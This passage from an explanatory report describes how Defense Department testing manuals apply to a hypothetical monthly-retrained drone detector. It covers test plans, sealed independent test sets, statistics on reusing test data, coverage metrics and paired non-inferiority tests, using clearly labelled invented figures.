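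Gaps can open when the monitoring plan is in the TEMP, the triggers are in the sustainment plan and the training schedule is in the test plans. Suppose recall is 0.95 by day and 0.75 at night, and monitoring staff report that 30% of drones now come at night. The sustainment plan triggers a new operational test if recall drops below 0.90, but the test plan measures recall on the original mix of images, only 10% of which are from the night. Measured recall stays at 0.93, so no new test is triggered, even though recall on the current mix is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.89. Each document might look reasonable to someone who read it alone. The manual does not require the programme to copy the trigger criteria and training schedule into the TEMP, but it would be wise to do so, because one approver would then see all three together.

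### Which duties are binding

The Department of Defense says programmes and testers "must" provide the eleven items, the programme manager's sustainment plan and the contents of the test plans. It says they "may" test the model by itself, which includes examining it as a separate component, tracking its security, bias and stability during training, and repeating the training until it meets its required metrics. The manual also warns that the same training data can produce different models on different runs. Retraining the detector on the same images could therefore give the testers a different model.

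The rules require testing the model inside the complete system. The tests must cover how the model interacts with other components and with users, the consequences of errors, and any behaviour that emerges as the system learns from the data it processes. If the developer compresses the model to fit a smaller processor, the evaluation must also consider the effects of compression.

This division suits operational testing but is awkward for a monthly release. Tests of the model alone are the easiest to repeat every month, but they are mostly optional, and the compulsory tests need cameras, guards and sometimes flying drones. The test organisations must automate as much of their functional, regression, performance and security testing as possible. This helps, but automation cannot replace testing with real guards, including those who are bored during a night shift.

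A "must" in a departmental manual is also weaker than a law. The operational test office can approve exceptions for programmes on its oversight list, but the manual names no one to approve them for other programmes. The list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some programmes had finished testing or ended, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The January 2026 strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which, as War on the Rocks explains, can waive testing requirements that do not come from statute. A programme manager who finds the eleven items burdensome can therefore take the complaint to the board.

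### How large a change requires a new test?

The programme manager has to set trigger criteria, but the Department of Defense's manual doesn't specify what they should measure or where the threshold should lie. It would allow "any new version of the model" as a criterion, which would send the drone detector back to the operational testers twelve times a year. It would also allow "recall below 0.80", which might never send the detector back, even though the required recall is 0.90.

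The manual also does not specify who decides that a trigger has been met, how soon the test must follow or whether the system stays in service in the meantime. Drift detection must be "timely", but the acceptable delay is much shorter for an air base under attack than for a payroll system.

There is a good case for leaving the threshold to each programme, because no single number would suit both of those systems. The size of a change would also be hard to define in general terms, because what matters is its effect on performance, which the programme can learn only by testing. Counting changed parameters is useless when retraining can alter all of them. Counting new training images is little better, since a few hundred badly labelled ones may harm performance more than many thousands of good ones improve it.

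The programme can run a cheap test on recorded images for every new version and use the result to decide whether to hold a second test with guards and target drones. This avoids the circularity of running a test to find out whether that same test is needed. The manual allows this approach but doesn't require it. The weakness is that the programme manager writes the criteria for holding the second test and also has to bear its cost and delay. The approver of the TEMP is the obvious check on that conflict of interest, but only if the criteria are in the TEMP.

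### The approval clock

The 30-day deadline and the ban on operational testing before approval would delay every monthly release that needed its own TEMP. In the following example, the developer finishes one version of the detector on 1 June and the next on 1 July. Writing a plan takes five days, approval takes 20, testing takes seven and analysis takes three. The middle column shows what happens if each version has its own newly approved TEMP.

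| Step | New TEMP for each version | Procedure already approved |
|---|---|---|
| Developer finishes June's version | 1 June | 1 June |
| Team submits the TEMP | 6 June | Not needed |
| Approver signs | 26 June | Not needed |
| Testers finish | 3 July | 8 June |
| Decision, and start of service | 6 July | 11 June |
| July's version replaces it | 5 August | 11 July |
| Age of June's version while in service | 35 to 65 days | 10 to 40 days |

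*All dates and durations are invented, except for the 30-day rule.*

If each version needs a new TEMP, the decision on June's model comes five days after July's model is ready. The programme could overlap the cycles, as in the table, and still release one version a month. But the paperwork would make every model 25 days older when it reached the bases, and the approver would have to read twelve TEMPs a year. If a version failed, the corrected version would need its own TEMP and the process would start again.

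For a listed programme, a shorter deadline requires agreement from the operational test office, the operational test agency, the live-fire organisations and the programme office. For an unlisted programme, the milestone decision authority replaces the operational test office. Even if they all agreed on three days, they would still have to sign twelve TEMPs a year, and with so little time for each, approvers would probably stop reading them closely.

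The practical solution is for the TEMP to include a procedure for change. The approver would sign once for a defined kind of update, and monthly versions within that definition would go through the agreed tests without a new TEMP. Neither manual explicitly describes this arrangement, but several provisions support it. The decision support key in the general manual already provides for multiple updates after fielding. For each test event, the TEMP may give either the scope or "the process by which scope will be determined". Software programmes have to fit their testing to regular deliveries. Under 5000.101, operational testing of AI must keep pace with model development, which would be hard if testers had to wait 25 days for a plan.

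The best argument against this reading is also in the general manual, under which the TEMP "will be updated and re-approved" for each later acquisition decision on the programme's pathway. If replacing the model counts as such a decision, a standing procedure would evade the rule. The programme would therefore do well to settle the point in the TEMP, by listing monthly retraining as an update under an approved procedure and stating which changes, such as a new camera, need a revised TEMP. An approver who objects can then refuse to approve the TEMP before the first release.

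Besides a standing TEMP, the detector needs one test plan that covers every monthly test, with the model version as the entry that changes. The TEMP has to name who reviews and approves the plan for each event, so twelve separate plans a year could bring back the delay that the standing TEMP is meant to avoid.

### Guidebooks and the Chief Digital and AI Office

A manual for operational testing gives little help with the months of engineering that come first. The Department's developmental testers have covered that period in advisory guidebooks. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity and information systems, explained in slides for a webinar on the first guidebook that instructions and manuals set requirements, while guidebooks give practitioners detailed help with meeting them.

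The Department of Defense published a guidebook on AI-enabled systems in February 2025 through the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The guidebook takes a stronger view of change than the manual does, and it is the source of the demand, mentioned earlier, for evaluations that hold beyond the tested version of a model. Its advice is not binding, but the Under Secretary also approves the developmental part of the TEMP for the largest programmes, so their managers would be unwise to ignore it.

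In September, the Department of Defense (2025) then published a guidebook on the developmental testing of autonomous systems. It summarises policies on general testing, simulation, cybersecurity, data and AI adoption, and autonomous weapons, which a test team would otherwise have to find separately. The longest summary, about three pages, covers Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapon systems. The guidebook creates no new obligations, but the directive is binding. The directive would have little bearing on a detector that only raises alarms. If the Air Force connected the detector to a gun that could fire without a guard's decision, the programme would have to satisfy the directive as well as the eleven items.

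The Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the Department of Defense's work on AI policy and assurance, published frameworks for testing AI in 2024. Under 5000.101, the office sets policy on how programmes define requirements that demonstrate the ethical principles, but on testing it issues "guidance, methodologies, and best practices", so the frameworks help a team plan its tests without obliging it to run any. The manual does not cite the frameworks. It does cite the office's Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection of assessments and tools for checking a project against the ethical principles, and refers programmes to it for the details of item 8.

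Guidebook procedures are advisory, but if the detector's TEMP adopts one, the testers can hold the programme manager to it.

### Revisions since December 2024

As of July 2026, the Department of War still listed manual 5000.101 under its original date, with no changes. The DAU log of policy updates, last updated in April 2026, lists no revision of the parent instruction on operational and live-fire testing. GAO, the congressional watchdog that conducted the survey of AI officials, has recommended that the Department revise its test policies to require iterative testing.

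Rules for developmental testing have advanced further on cybersecurity than on AI. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual that took effect in February, prescribes procedures for testing systems against cyberattack during development. The Department listed no equivalent for AI, and developmental testers still had only the guidebooks for it. The exclusion of generative AI also remained in place, 19 months after the Department promised to revisit it when the methods matured.

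## Test data

Recall determines whether a version of the drone detector may enter service, and it depends on the test images as much as on the model. A programme manager could raise recall by adding sunny daylight images to the test. The TEMP must therefore specify which images the testers use, who may see them and how often.

### The four datasets

The Department of Defense requires an independent test dataset in addition to the usual training, validation and test sets, and has different rules about who may see each one.

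| Dataset | Purpose | Who has it | Example for the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fit the model's parameters; never used to judge operational performance | Developer, with access for testers | 80,000 images from four bases |
| Validation | Check learning and choose settings | Developer, with access for testers | 10,000 images from the same bases |
| Test | Find the strengths and limits of the finished model | Developer and testers | 5,000 images from the same bases |
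| Independent test | Judge operational performance | Testers and the trusted agent | The 1,000 drone images from the operational test |

*All entries in the last column are invented.*

Developers and testers share the ordinary test set so that both score the detector the same way. If they get different results, they can rerun the same images and find out why. But a developer who can open the test images can study every miss and collect more training images like it. This may well improve the detector, but after a few rounds the test set becomes a second validation set.

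The independent test dataset avoids this because the developer never sees it. It must be realistic, draw on existing scenarios such as those used in defence planning, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. It must also mix familiar conditions with new ones. For the detector, the dataset might include a party balloon, a camera with ice on its lens, and drones over a base that is missing from the training images.

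The independent set must have no item in common with the other three. This rule is not enough for video. If the training set contains one frame of a flight and the independent set contains the next, the model is tested on an image nearly identical to one it was trained on. The programme should therefore assign each whole flight to a single set.

### The trusted agent

Under the Department of Defense's manual, the trusted agent must help maintain the test sets and help the testers identify and hold back data that the developer did not use for training.

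The Department does not define "trusted agent" or say who qualifies. A government laboratory, a non-profit research centre or a separate office in the test agency could serve as one. The developer's staff are ineligible because they are not allowed to see the data.

One of the agent's most useful tasks would be to check whether the test data overlaps with the developer's training images. The developer can't do this because it isn't allowed to open the test data, but the agent can if the contract gives it access to both. The TEMP should name the agent and state who pays for the work, because an agent who depends on the programme manager for next year's budget may find it hard to refuse a request to see the images that the detector missed.

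### Collecting, labelling and sealing the images

The test team schedules flights to match the conditions listed in part one of the TEMP. For every image, it records the date, base, camera, light, weather, drone type and distance so that testers can later split or reweight the results by any of these factors.

Two people then label each image without seeing the model's answer or each other's, and a third settles disagreements. Wrong labels limit the score a good model can get. If 20 of the 1,000 objects labeled as drones are really gulls, a perfect detector has a measured recall of 0.98, and a model could score higher only by mistaking gulls for drones. The Department of Defense's guidebook for developmental testers therefore covers evaluating datasets as well as the models trained on them.

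Labelling can be quick. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that automatically tests each new version of a model. The paper assumes two seconds per label, and at that rate two to four engineers can label 30,000 to 60,000 items in a day. Labelling a distant speck in a dark image would take longer, and flying target drones in fog to collect images would cost far more than labelling them.

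The agent seals the set by storing it where the developer has no access and logging every use. The agent also records a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, which would reveal any later change to them, including deliberate poisoning. The developer delivers each model to the testers, who run it on their own computers and send back only the agreed result. The manual also calls for test data to be "visible" and "accessible", which for this dataset can only mean to the testers.

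### Data cards and synthetic images

Besides a dataset's sources, labelling and intended use, its data card covers how people processed and protected the data. The Department of Defense also gives decisions that affect the model's performance as an example of what to include. A card for the detector's independent set might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | Test flights at two bases, March to May |
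| Labelling | Two labellers per image; a third settled 41 disagreements |
| Composition | 900 day images and 100 night images, all real |
| Known gaps | No snow; no fixed-wing drones at night |
| Decisions | Team removed images in which the drone covers fewer than 12 pixels |
| Access | Test agency and trusted agent |
| Uses so far | 3 of 12 |

*All entries are invented.*

When the team removed the drones that covered the fewest pixels, it also removed the most distant ones, so the recall score doesn't show how early the guards would get a warning.

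An early version of the TEMP goes to bidders, so the card should not reveal too much. It can disclose that the set includes night flights, which the requirement already implies, but it should not disclose that every night image shows the same quadcopter above the same hangar.

Software can generate synthetic images of scenes that are too rare or dangerous to stage. The Department allows them in both the training set and the independent set, but the operational and live-fire test plans must clearly define which data are real and which are synthetic. This rule does not apply to the TEMP, but the data card is an obvious place to record the same information.

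The distinction matters because a model trained on a generator's images may do unusually well on other images from that generator. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 test images are real and the detector finds 704 of those drones, a recall of 0.88. It also finds 198 of the 200 synthetic drones. Overall recall is 902 out of 1,000, so the detector passes with 0.90 even though it failed on every kind of image that came from a camera. Separate scores would show this immediately. (These figures are invented.)

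### How reuse wears out a test set

Every test score depends partly on luck. Suppose twelve models each have a true recall of 0.90 and make independent errors. If each is tested on 1,000 images, the highest score will be about 0.915 on average. A developer who chooses the model with that score can expect slightly lower recall in the field.

A larger test set reduces the luck. For a single model and *n* independent images of drones, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measured recall is wrong by *e* or more to 2exp(−2*ne*²). With *k* models, the probability that at least one score is that far out is at most *k* times as large. If the programme accepts a failure probability of *d*, it can set 2*k* exp(−2*ne*²) equal to *d* and solve for *n*:

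*n* = ln(2*k*/*d*) / (2*e*²)

With *e* = 0.03 and *d* = 0.05, testing one version takes 2,050 images and testing twelve takes 3,430. The increase is only two-thirds because *k* is inside the logarithm.

The bound is cautious because it holds whatever the true recall is. If recall is near 0.93, the usual approximation gives a margin of 0.03 for one version with only about 280 images. But the bound covers only one recall figure per version. To measure recall by day and by night to within 0.03 for all twelve versions, the programme would need 3,815 daytime images and 3,815 night-time images, or 7,630 in total. Images from the same flight are not independent, so the real requirement is closer to 7,630 flights than 7,630 images.

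The formula also requires the developer to choose all *k* versions without seeing earlier results on these images. Otherwise, July's model depends partly on June's result, which depends on the images, so the model is no longer independent of the data testers use to score it.

Renggli and colleagues deal with this by counting every model that the developer might have submitted. If the developer learns only whether each version passed, there is one possible first version, two possible second versions, depending on the first result, and four possible third versions. Over twelve releases, this makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2,048 = 4,095 possible models, just under 2¹². The guarantee has to cover them all because nobody knows in advance which will appear. Replacing *k* with 2*ᵏ* in the formula gives about 6,670 images. Each further use adds about 385 images, and a corrected version that the developer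 resubmits after a failure counts as a use.

The same counting argument shows why testers should reveal as little as possible:

| What the developer learns between versions | Drone images needed for twelve versions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,430 |
| Pass or fail | 6,670 |
| Recall to the nearest percentage point | 30,300 |
| Anything, because testers use a fresh set each time | 41,160 |

*Calculated for* e *= 0.03 and* d *= 0.05; rounded.*

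The figure in the top row doesn't apply to the detector. Renggli and colleagues' system can hide results from developers by sending them to someone else, but once the bases install July's version, the developer knows that it passed. The programme should therefore plan for 6,670 images. With the 1,000 it has, the guaranteed margin over twelve releases is 0.08, so if the measured recall were 0.93, the true recall could be as low as 0.85.

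### Does reuse matter in practice?

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed the danger of reusing test data. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout (test) items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that happened to correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63% because it combined many small chance correlations.

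They also proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout data. If a model does about equally well on the training and holdout sets, the algorithm returns only the training score. If the scores differ too much, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. After doing this a fixed number of times, it stops answering. In the same experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% score.

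But the simulated analyst checked 10,000 attributes against the holdout set, while the detector's developer would get twelve pass-or-fail results a year. The experiment shows that reusing a holdout set can inflate a score, but it is a poor guide to how much twelve such results would inflate it.

Evidence from real image classifiers is more reassuring. Researchers had reused the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt both test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and scored old and new models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

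The pattern across models suggests that ten years of reuse did not cause those losses. If developers had fitted their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most. Instead, the best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of models hardly changed. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by choosing the easiest images from their candidate pool.

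This is good evidence that ordinary engineering damages a test set less than the theory allows. It doesn't settle the matter for the detector, because those test sets were larger than 1,000 images and the researchers' pay didn't depend on passing. The programme should still send back only a pass or a fail, because doing so costs almost nothing. Buying 41,160 images to rule out every possible effect of reuse would waste money.

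Applying the worst-case formula too strictly may also lead testers to reject good updates. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem for medical software, where test data are scarce. Several of the researchers worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, which has considered letting manufacturers update such software after approval. Their procedures also release only a pass or a fail, but when a version passes, they reassign its share of the permitted error probability to later tests. They also take account of how similar successive versions are. In experiments, the procedures kept wrongful approvals within the chosen limit and approved substantially more of the beneficial updates than earlier methods did. The detector's monthly versions would share most of their training images, so they are good candidates for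 this approach.

### Does the test set cover the operating conditions?

A sealed, correctly labelled set of 6,670 images can't be used to measure how a system performs in snow if none of the images show snow. The Department of Defense requires operational test agencies to define adequate testing. Its examples include metrics for how far the test data differ from the training data, and for whether the combinations of features found in the operating environment also occur in the test data.

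Combinatorial coverage measures the combinations. The testers choose some factors, such as light and weather, and list the values each can take. They then count how many combinations of *t* values the dataset contains. If *Dₜ* is the set of those combinations and *Uₜ* is the set of all possible ones, coverage is

*CCₜ*(*D*) = |*Dₜ*| / |*Uₜ*|

Suppose the detector's 1,000 images are distributed like this:

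| | Clear | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, quadcopter | 600 | 100 | 0 |
| Day, fixed-wing | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Night, quadcopter | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Night, fixed-wing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*All figures are invented.*

The set covers four of the twelve cells, so three-way coverage is 0.33. There are six possible pairs of light and weather, four of light and drone type, and six of weather and drone type. The images contain three of each kind, or 9 of the 16 pairs, so two-way coverage is 0.56. The seven missing pairs include night with fog and night with fixed-wing drones.

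Three more kinds of flight would cover all seven missing pairs: a fixed-wing drone at night in fog, a quadcopter by day in snow, and a fixed-wing drone at night in snow. Covering pairs instead of full combinations avoids more testing as the number of factors grows. Ten factors with four values each have more than a million full combinations but only 720 pairs. Software testers have long used this approach because interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures in ordinary software.

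Coverage against every possible combination can be misleading, since a desert base doesn't need snow. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) therefore defined a measure that compares two datasets with each other. For field images *B* and test images *A*, it is the share of combinations in *B* that are missing from *A*:

*SDCCₜ*(*B*, *A*) = |*Bₜ* \ *Aₜ*| / |*Bₜ*|

Suppose this month's field images show a quadcopter on a clear day, a fixed-wing drone on a clear night and a quadcopter on a foggy night. They contain nine pairs, and the test set lacks two of them (night with fog, and night with fixed-wing), so the measure is 2/9, or 0.22. The measure ignores how often a pair occurs. A single foggy night image would count as coverage but would give almost no information about recall in those conditions, so the TEMP should also set a minimum number of images for each pair.

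In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) investigated whether coverage predicts performance. They trained a neural network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by its digit, whether it contained a closed loop, its ink density, and its region on a map of visual similarity that a second network had learned. They counted an image as uncovered if any pair of its values appeared in none of the upright images.

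| Rotation | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% |

The network did much worse on uncovered images at every angle, so coverage was useful for finding hard cases. But the network also failed on half the covered images at 45 degrees, so coverage did not guarantee success. The share of new combinations, meaning those in the rotated digits but not the upright ones, did not predict accuracy for a whole dataset. It was 0.07 at both 15 and 75 degrees, while overall accuracy was 95% at 15 degrees and 20% at 75. The reverse measure, the share of the upright digits' combinations that were missing from the rotated ones, tracked accuracy much better.

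The result also depended on the choice of factors. When Cody and colleagues left out the map of visual similarity, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared, because rotation barely affects the loops or ink density. The detector's grid could have the same weakness. If the model mostly misses drones in front of trees, a full grid of light, weather and drone type would not reveal that problem.

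In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) repeated the exercise on six small datasets, on subjects from wine to breast cancer. Coverage usually differed between the items that the models got right and those they got wrong, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the dataset. Some of the difference may also be an artefact of group size, because the measure counts training combinations that are absent from a group of test items, and a small group of errors will lack more of them. Cody and Freeman then tried transforming the data to separate the classes more clearly before measuring coverage. This helped in 10 of 18 comparisons and made things worse in three, all on a dataset about rice.

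Coverage is therefore a good way to decide which flights to book next. It can't replace measured recall, so it would be a mistake to accept "95% coverage" in a TEMP as evidence of effectiveness.

### Growth and the loss of comparison

Testers change the test when they fill gaps in the test data. The detector's TEMP provides for 200 new drone images a month, half of them taken at night. Suppose the testers add these to the original 1,000 images and keep scoring the same locked model, whose recall stays at 0.95 by day and 0.75 by night.

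| Months of growth | Images | Night share | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 25% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 28% | 0.89 |
| 12 | 3,400 | 38% | 0.87 |

*All figures are invented.*

The model fails in the fourth month without having changed. If drones really have begun to come at night, the lower score is more accurate, and the programme should act on it. But someone who saw only the overall figures would conclude that the detector was getting worse. The opposite error is more dangerous. A retrained model that had become worse could appear to improve because the month's new images were easy.

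Recording light and weather helps only partly, because images can also differ in ways that nobody recorded. Recht and colleagues carefully copied the ImageNet procedure, including the instructions for labellers, but models still scored at least 11 points lower on the new test set. A programme that replaces its test set should expect scores to change even when it tries to keep everything the same.

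Testers can divide the independent test set into a fixed core and an extension made up of dated monthly batches. The core keeps the same images from one release to the next, so its scores stay comparable. The score on recent batches shows how the detector handles current conditions. Testers report the two scores separately, and the TEMP sets a threshold for each. They also run the previous model on every new batch to tell whether a low score comes from harder images or a worse model.

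The developer will also want new flights for training. The agent should randomly assign each flight to the developer or the extension before anyone has run a model on it. If the developer chose first, the extension would contain only the flights the developer didn't want.

The extension's own weakness is its small sample size. If 200 images are used only once, the formula gives a margin of about 0.10, which is too wide to distinguish a recall of 0.90 from one of 0.80. Pooling six months of batches gives 1,200 images and a margin of 0.04, but some of those images are then half a year old and the testers have already used them several times. An air base whose threats change quickly might accept the wider margin or pay for more flights.

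### Retiring a test set

The core wears out faster than the extension because the testers use all of it for every release. Renggli and colleagues' system counts the uses and raises an alarm at the agreed number. The detector's TEMP could allow twelve uses, including resubmissions, which would mean a new core about once a year. The programme should also retire images early if their labels are no longer right or if they have leaked to the developer.

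Before the testers retire the old core, they should score the same model on both cores. If it gets 0.93 on the old core and 0.89 on the new one, the new images are about four points harder for that model. The difference may vary between models, as the CIFAR-10 results showed, so it's worth scoring several older versions too.

Renggli and colleagues suggest giving the retired images to the detector's developer as validation data. The developer would probably learn a good deal from the 70 drones that the first model missed. Once the developer has them, the images can never return to the independent set.

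## Testing each retrained version

The developer finishes a new version of the drone detector on 1 June, and the testers have a week to run the release test, which is the set of tests the new version must pass before it replaces the one in the cameras. A week is far too short to repeat the initial operational test, so the testers have to work out what the retraining could have affected, test that thoroughly, and look for signs of damage elsewhere.

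### The version record

The testers first need to know how the developer made the new version. Because a training run depends partly on chance, a useful record covers the sources of randomness as well as the training images. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) lists several of these sources, including the starting values of the parameters, the order of the training examples, and differences between versions of the software libraries.

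| Item | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 80,000 from four bases | 84,000 from the same bases |
| Image preparation | Blurred images removed; all scaled to one size | Same |
| Training code and libraries | Build 41 | Build 41 |
| Random seed | 7 | 8 |
| Penalty in training for a missed drone | Three times that for a false alarm | Same |
| Alarm threshold | 0.60 | 0.60 |
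| Fingerprint of the parameter file | 9c41… | e07a… |

*All entries are invented.*

The developer made the two versions the same way except for 4,000 newer images and the seed, a number that fixes the random elements of training. If the alarm threshold had also dropped, recall could have risen without the model learning anything. The penalty matters too, because training adjusts the parameters to improve one score that the developer has chosen. In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense therefore wants testers to find out what that score rewards and whether it matches the mission.

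The Department also advises keeping test data from the whole development history. For the detector, this should include each version's overall score and its answer to every test image. The answers take up little space, and testers need them to compare versions image by image.

The fingerprint ties the test result to one file, so the release test would not cover a model that a base had rebuilt for itself.

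### Four classes of change

How much testing a new version needs depends on what has changed. The Department's guidebook makes the same point about revalidating data and models after fielding, but a TEMP needs to be more specific. It could, for example, list a few classes of change and how thoroughly to test each.

| Class of change | Example | Depth of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, same data source | Newer images from the same bases | Recorded images, comparison with earlier versions, short check with guards |
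| New data source | Images from a fifth base, in the Arctic | The same, plus independent test images from that base and flights there |
| New task | Telling armed drones from unarmed ones | New requirement, new labels, full trial with guards, revised TEMP |
| New hardware | A smaller processor | Recorded images run on the new processor, timing, heat and interference tests, flights |

*A possible scheme for the hypothetical detector.*

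If a change belongs to two classes, the testers do the work for both. If it fits no class, they treat it as a new task until someone with authority decides otherwise.

The developer will know first what has changed but has a reason to call every change routine. The testers should therefore assign the class themselves by comparing the new version's record with the old one's, and they should also look at the images. If half of the 4,000 new images came from a camera that the base had moved to a different roof, "same data source" would understate the change.

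Classes help ration the time of operational testers, who can't attend every release. In his slides *Test Design Policies and Practices*, Beyrodt (2023), a test design director, called continuous operational testing of systems with AI "not executable" and put operational regression tests into follow-on testing instead. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends continuous testing, but for developmental testers, who can automate much more of it.

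### Training the same version five times

A retrained detector may score higher because of the new images or because of a lucky random seed. To separate the two, the developer can train the model five times with the same images and code but a different seed each time. In an invented example, recall on the ordinary test set is 0.921, 0.927, 0.929, 0.935 and 0.938. The mean is 0.930 and the standard deviation is 0.007, so an improvement of 0.005 over last month could easily come from the seed. Some of the spread also reflects the limited number of test images.

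Two training runs can produce models with the same score but different predictions. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers of the same design that differed only in their random starting values. Both were right on 78.3% of the ImageNet validation images, but their predictions differed on 10.4% of the images.

The release test scores the single model that the bases will install, so a model that turns out badly because of its random seed should fail. Repeated training is more useful for judging the developer's procedure, and therefore for predicting how future versions will perform. If scores from five runs ranged from 0.85 to 0.95, the programme could expect some monthly versions to fail and should plan to keep the old version in service for longer.

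If five training runs a month cost too much, the programme could do them once a quarter and whenever the training code changes. The developer should use validation images to choose which run to submit. The testers should keep the independent set out of the exercise, because each use makes it less independent.

### From the model alone to the guards

Software teams already test updates in stages. The Department of Defense's *Software Developmental Test and Evaluation in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) places regression tests at three points in DevSecOps, which combines development, security and operations in one rapid cycle. The tests run while the team builds the software, before release to a trial environment, and before release to the real one. After each round of tests, someone must decide at a control gate whether the software may go further.

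For a learned component, the test at a gate has to be statistical. A wrong answer from a conventional program means it has a bug, but a detector can give some wrong answers and still pass if its share of satisfactory answers is above a threshold. The Department adds a more basic check of whether the developer has connected the parts of the neural network properly. A detector with a wiring mistake might still find most drones, so testers would not find the fault from its recall alone.

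The detector's seven days might look like this:

| Days | Test | Condition for going further |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check the fingerprint; compare answers on 100 known images with the developer's | No mismatch |
| 2–3 | Run old and new versions on recorded images, with and without drones | Recall of at least 0.90; recall no more than 2 points below the old version's; no large rise in false alarms |
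| 4–5 | Play recorded video through the real processor and data link | Alarms reach the guard post within two seconds |
| 6–7 | Fly ten drones past cameras watched by guards | No unexplained miss; guards respond as before |

*All entries are invented.*

The tests that need the fewest resources come first. The Department of Defense notes that manual work, complexity and preparation time all grow as the test environment becomes more realistic. If a version fails on day 2, testing has used only some computer time. By day 7 it has also used pilots and guards, and a failure then may send the developer back to the training data.

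Some checks on recorded images need few labels or none. In metamorphic testing, testers change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the answer. For example, if the detector finds a drone in an image, it should also find it in the mirror image. Testers can also run both versions on a month of unlabelled video from the bases and have people label only the images on which the versions disagree. This shows which version finds more drones, but it doesn't measure recall, because both versions may have missed the same drones.

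Ten flights are too few to measure recall. If recall had dropped from 0.93 to 0.85, the guards would probably see one or two misses instead of none or one, and nobody could distinguish that from chance. The flights can reveal large faults, however. If an installation mistake made the system miss half of all drones, it would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of detecting all ten.

### Two versions on the same 1,000 images

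The old version found 930 of the 1,000 drones. The new one finds 935, but not the same 930 and five more.

| | New version finds the drone | New version misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version found it | 890 | 40 | 930 |
| Old version missed it | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

*All figures are invented.*

Both versions saw the same images, so the 915 on which they agree cannot help to decide which is better. McNemar's test uses only the 85 on which they disagree. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the two kinds should be about equally common. The test statistic is

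(45 − 40)² / (45 + 40) = 25/85 ≈ 0.29

The test statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Two equally good versions would differ by five or more images over half the time, so the testers have no evidence that the new version is better.

They don't have evidence that it is equally good, either. With few enough images, hardly any difference would be significant, and a programme that released every version "not significantly worse" than the last could pass bad versions by testing them badly. The testers therefore calculate how much worse the new version could plausibly be. The measured change in recall is 5/1,000, or 0.005, and its standard error is

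√(85 − 5²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0092

The lower 95% bound on the change is then

0.005 − 1.645 × 0.0092 ≈ −0.010

The new version might be a point worse than the old one, but it is unlikely to be 2 points worse, so it passes if the TEMP allows a margin of 2 points. This is a non-inferiority test. Drug trials use the same kind of test to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one.

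Pairing the images makes the test more precise. With two separate sets of 1,000 images and the same scores, the bound would be about −0.013. Even with pairing, a version exactly as good as the old one would pass only about 70% of the time, given 1,000 images and this rate of disagreement. With the 6,670 images needed for a year of reuse, it would almost always pass. These figures again assume that the images are independent.

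The 2-point margin means the Air Force would accept up to 20 more missed drones per thousand in exchange for the other benefits of updating. Statistical analysis can't determine whether that tradeoff is acceptable, so someone has to be willing to sign off on it before the results come in.

The test also has to be run separately for day and night, because an overall result can conceal a trade between them.

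| | Old version | Newly missed | Newly found | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day (900 images) | 855 | 25 | 40 | 870 |
| Night (100 images) | 75 | 15 | 5 | 65 |
| All | 930 | 40 | 45 | 935 |

*All figures are invented.*

Recall at night has fallen from 0.75 to 0.65. McNemar's statistic for the night images is 10²/20 = 5, which is significant, so the version that passed overall is probably worse in the conditions where the detector was already weak. With only 20 disagreements the evidence isn't strong, and a programme that tests many subgroups will find some false differences. The result still justifies holding the release until someone has looked at the 15 night images that only the old version got right.

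### Negative flips

The 40 drones that the old version found and the new one misses are negative flips, and the 45 that only the new version finds are positive flips. A commander who looks only at overall recall can treat this as a net gain of five drones, but for guards who have worked with the old version for months, the gains don't cancel out the 40 new misses.

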